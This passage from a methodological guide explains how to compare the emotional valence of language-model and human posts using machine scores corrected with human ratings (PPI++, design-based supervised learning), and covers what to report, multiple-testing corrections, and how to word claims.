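The interval for the gap therefore runs from about −0.01 to 0.11. Because it includes zero, the data don't show a difference between model A and people. Counting the random error in the machine averages, including the effect of clustering, raises the margin of error only to about 0.07.

The data don't show that the sources are equal either, because the interval includes 0.1, the smallest gap that matters according to the researcher's written claim. Kaplan recommends that a study with a null result always state how large the true difference could still be, which here is about 0.11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05, the researcher would need about 1,000 rated posts per source.

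The method makes no assumption about how accurate the tool is, but it requires the rated posts to be a random sample of each source's posts. The researcher also has to finalize the tool before looking at the ratings, or the correction will probably be too small.

A poor tool can make the result worse than using the ratings alone. In the earlier example of a cautious model, true valence had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the tool's errors had one of 0.3. Averaging the ratings would then give about half the margin of the corrected average. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine scores a weight, w, that the data determine:

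corrected average = average rating + w × (average score of all posts − average score of the rated posts)

With w = 1 this is the same as the previous formula, and with w = 0 it uses only the ratings. According to *PPI++*, the tuned version is essentially never worse than either.

When some posts had a higher chance of selection than others, the researcher can use design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In its simplest form, an unrated post keeps its machine score and a rated post gets a corrected value:

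corrected value = score + (rating − score) ÷ chance of selection

Suppose the tool scores 20 similar posts at 0.5, readers would rate them all 0.2, and the researcher picks one of the 20 at random for rating. That post's corrected value is 0.5 − 0.3 ÷ 0.05, or −5.5, where 0.05 is its chance of being picked. This makes no sense as a score for one post, but the other 19 keep their 0.5, so the 20 values average exactly 0.2. The full method replaces the raw score with a rating predicted by a model trained on other rated posts.

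The method requires every post to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Every post therefore has to exist before the rating starts, and a new batch from model A would need new ratings. Egami and colleagues also show that even highly accurate labels need correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on four collections of texts. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference, but on one collection it was less accurate than using the expert labels alone. The researchers estimated five regression coefficients at once, so estimating a single average may require fewer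 labels.

All of these corrections treat the human ratings as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, instead define the truth as the label that a stated procedure would assign. For the 15,000 posts, that is the average rating from readers who follow the written definition of valence. Chew and Williams have an expert review a random sample of the rated items, chosen so that items on which two raters disagree are more likely to be included. In their tests, combining the ordinary ratings with the expert's reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone.

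### What to report

The results should show raw and corrected figures side by side, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a language model that judged whether two reviews made the same criticism. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the correction. They also need:

- the tool and its version, any cut-offs between labels, and the treatment of posts that got no score
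- coverage, average length and the share of unscored posts for each source
- the tool's errors on each source, with margins
- the number of parent posts as well as the number of replies
- the kinds of uncertainty that the intervals include

A single accuracy figure can't replace reporting the classifier's errors for each source. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) concludes that publishing a classifier's F1 does little to prevent biased results.

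The last item on the list matters most for language-model raters, because a different rater model or prompt would have given different scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Correcting the scores with human ratings removes much of the problem, because the correction is based on the error of the exact prompt and model that produced them.

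Two sources can have similar average valence but very different posts, so a paper should also report the spread of valence and the shares of strongly positive and strongly negative posts. The spread should come from human ratings if possible, because a tool's errors widen it. In the example of the cautious model, the valence of people's posts varied 3.3 times as much as that of the model's posts, but the tool's scores would show a ratio of only 1.7.

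The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the human posts. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the raw gap of 0.22 is 0.44 standard deviations and the corrected gap of 0.05 is 0.1. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a random post from model A would be more positive than a random human post 62% of the time using the raw gap and 53% using the corrected one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reported a similar measure alongside their p-values and found that many statistically significant differences between temperature settings were trivial.

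Another yardstick is how much human texts differ from each other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales each gap between model and human writing by how much two consecutive passages of human text differ. For the posts, the researcher could compare the gap between model A and people with the gap between two groups of people who replied to the same parent posts.

Comparing seven emotions across three pairs of sources takes 21 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, there would still be a 66% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 21, the next with 0.05 ÷ 20 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, and is meant to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported ones below a chosen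 level. Pagan and colleagues used it for their 194 word categories, where about ten would otherwise have looked significant by chance. Either method has to include every comparison the researcher ran, and neither corrects for a biased tool.

**Wording.** The claim should match the evidence, which Mohammad recommends for word counts and which applies equally to the other methods.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
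|---|---|
| Word counts only | Model A's replies contain a third more words from this anger list than people's replies |
| Scores without human ratings | VADER scores model A's replies 0.22 higher than people's |
| Scores corrected with ratings | Readers would rate model A's replies an estimated 0.05 more positive than people's (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11) |

None of this evidence supports the claim that model A is happier than people. Any claim about a difference between sources also needs to state the conditions it was tested under, such as the prompt, the model version, and the kind of text (for example, replies of about 20 words to public posts).

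### When to give up the comparison

Correction can still get the size of a gap wrong, as it did on Fiedler's biology questions. One judge's hit rate for one of the answering models was only 9 points above its false-alarm rate, so its verdicts on that model were almost uninformative. The best correction, a version of *PPI++* with separate ratings for each model, got the direction right but estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers in this position to weaken the claim rather than choose the estimate they like best.

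If the tool's hit rate is close to its false-alarm rate on any source, that is a good reason to drop the tool for the 15,000 posts and use the human ratings alone. Human ratings of 300 posts per source, with a standard deviation of 0.5, give a margin of ±0.08 for the gap in valence. That is only slightly wider than the corrected margin and requires no assumptions about the tool.

Other problems can't be corrected. If readers disagree too much about intensity, the researcher can only draw conclusions about valence. If the human posts answered different prompts from the models' posts and nobody can collect matching ones, the researcher can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the writer or the task. The researcher can still compare models A and B on identical prompts, with separate ratings for each, and limit the conclusion to the models.
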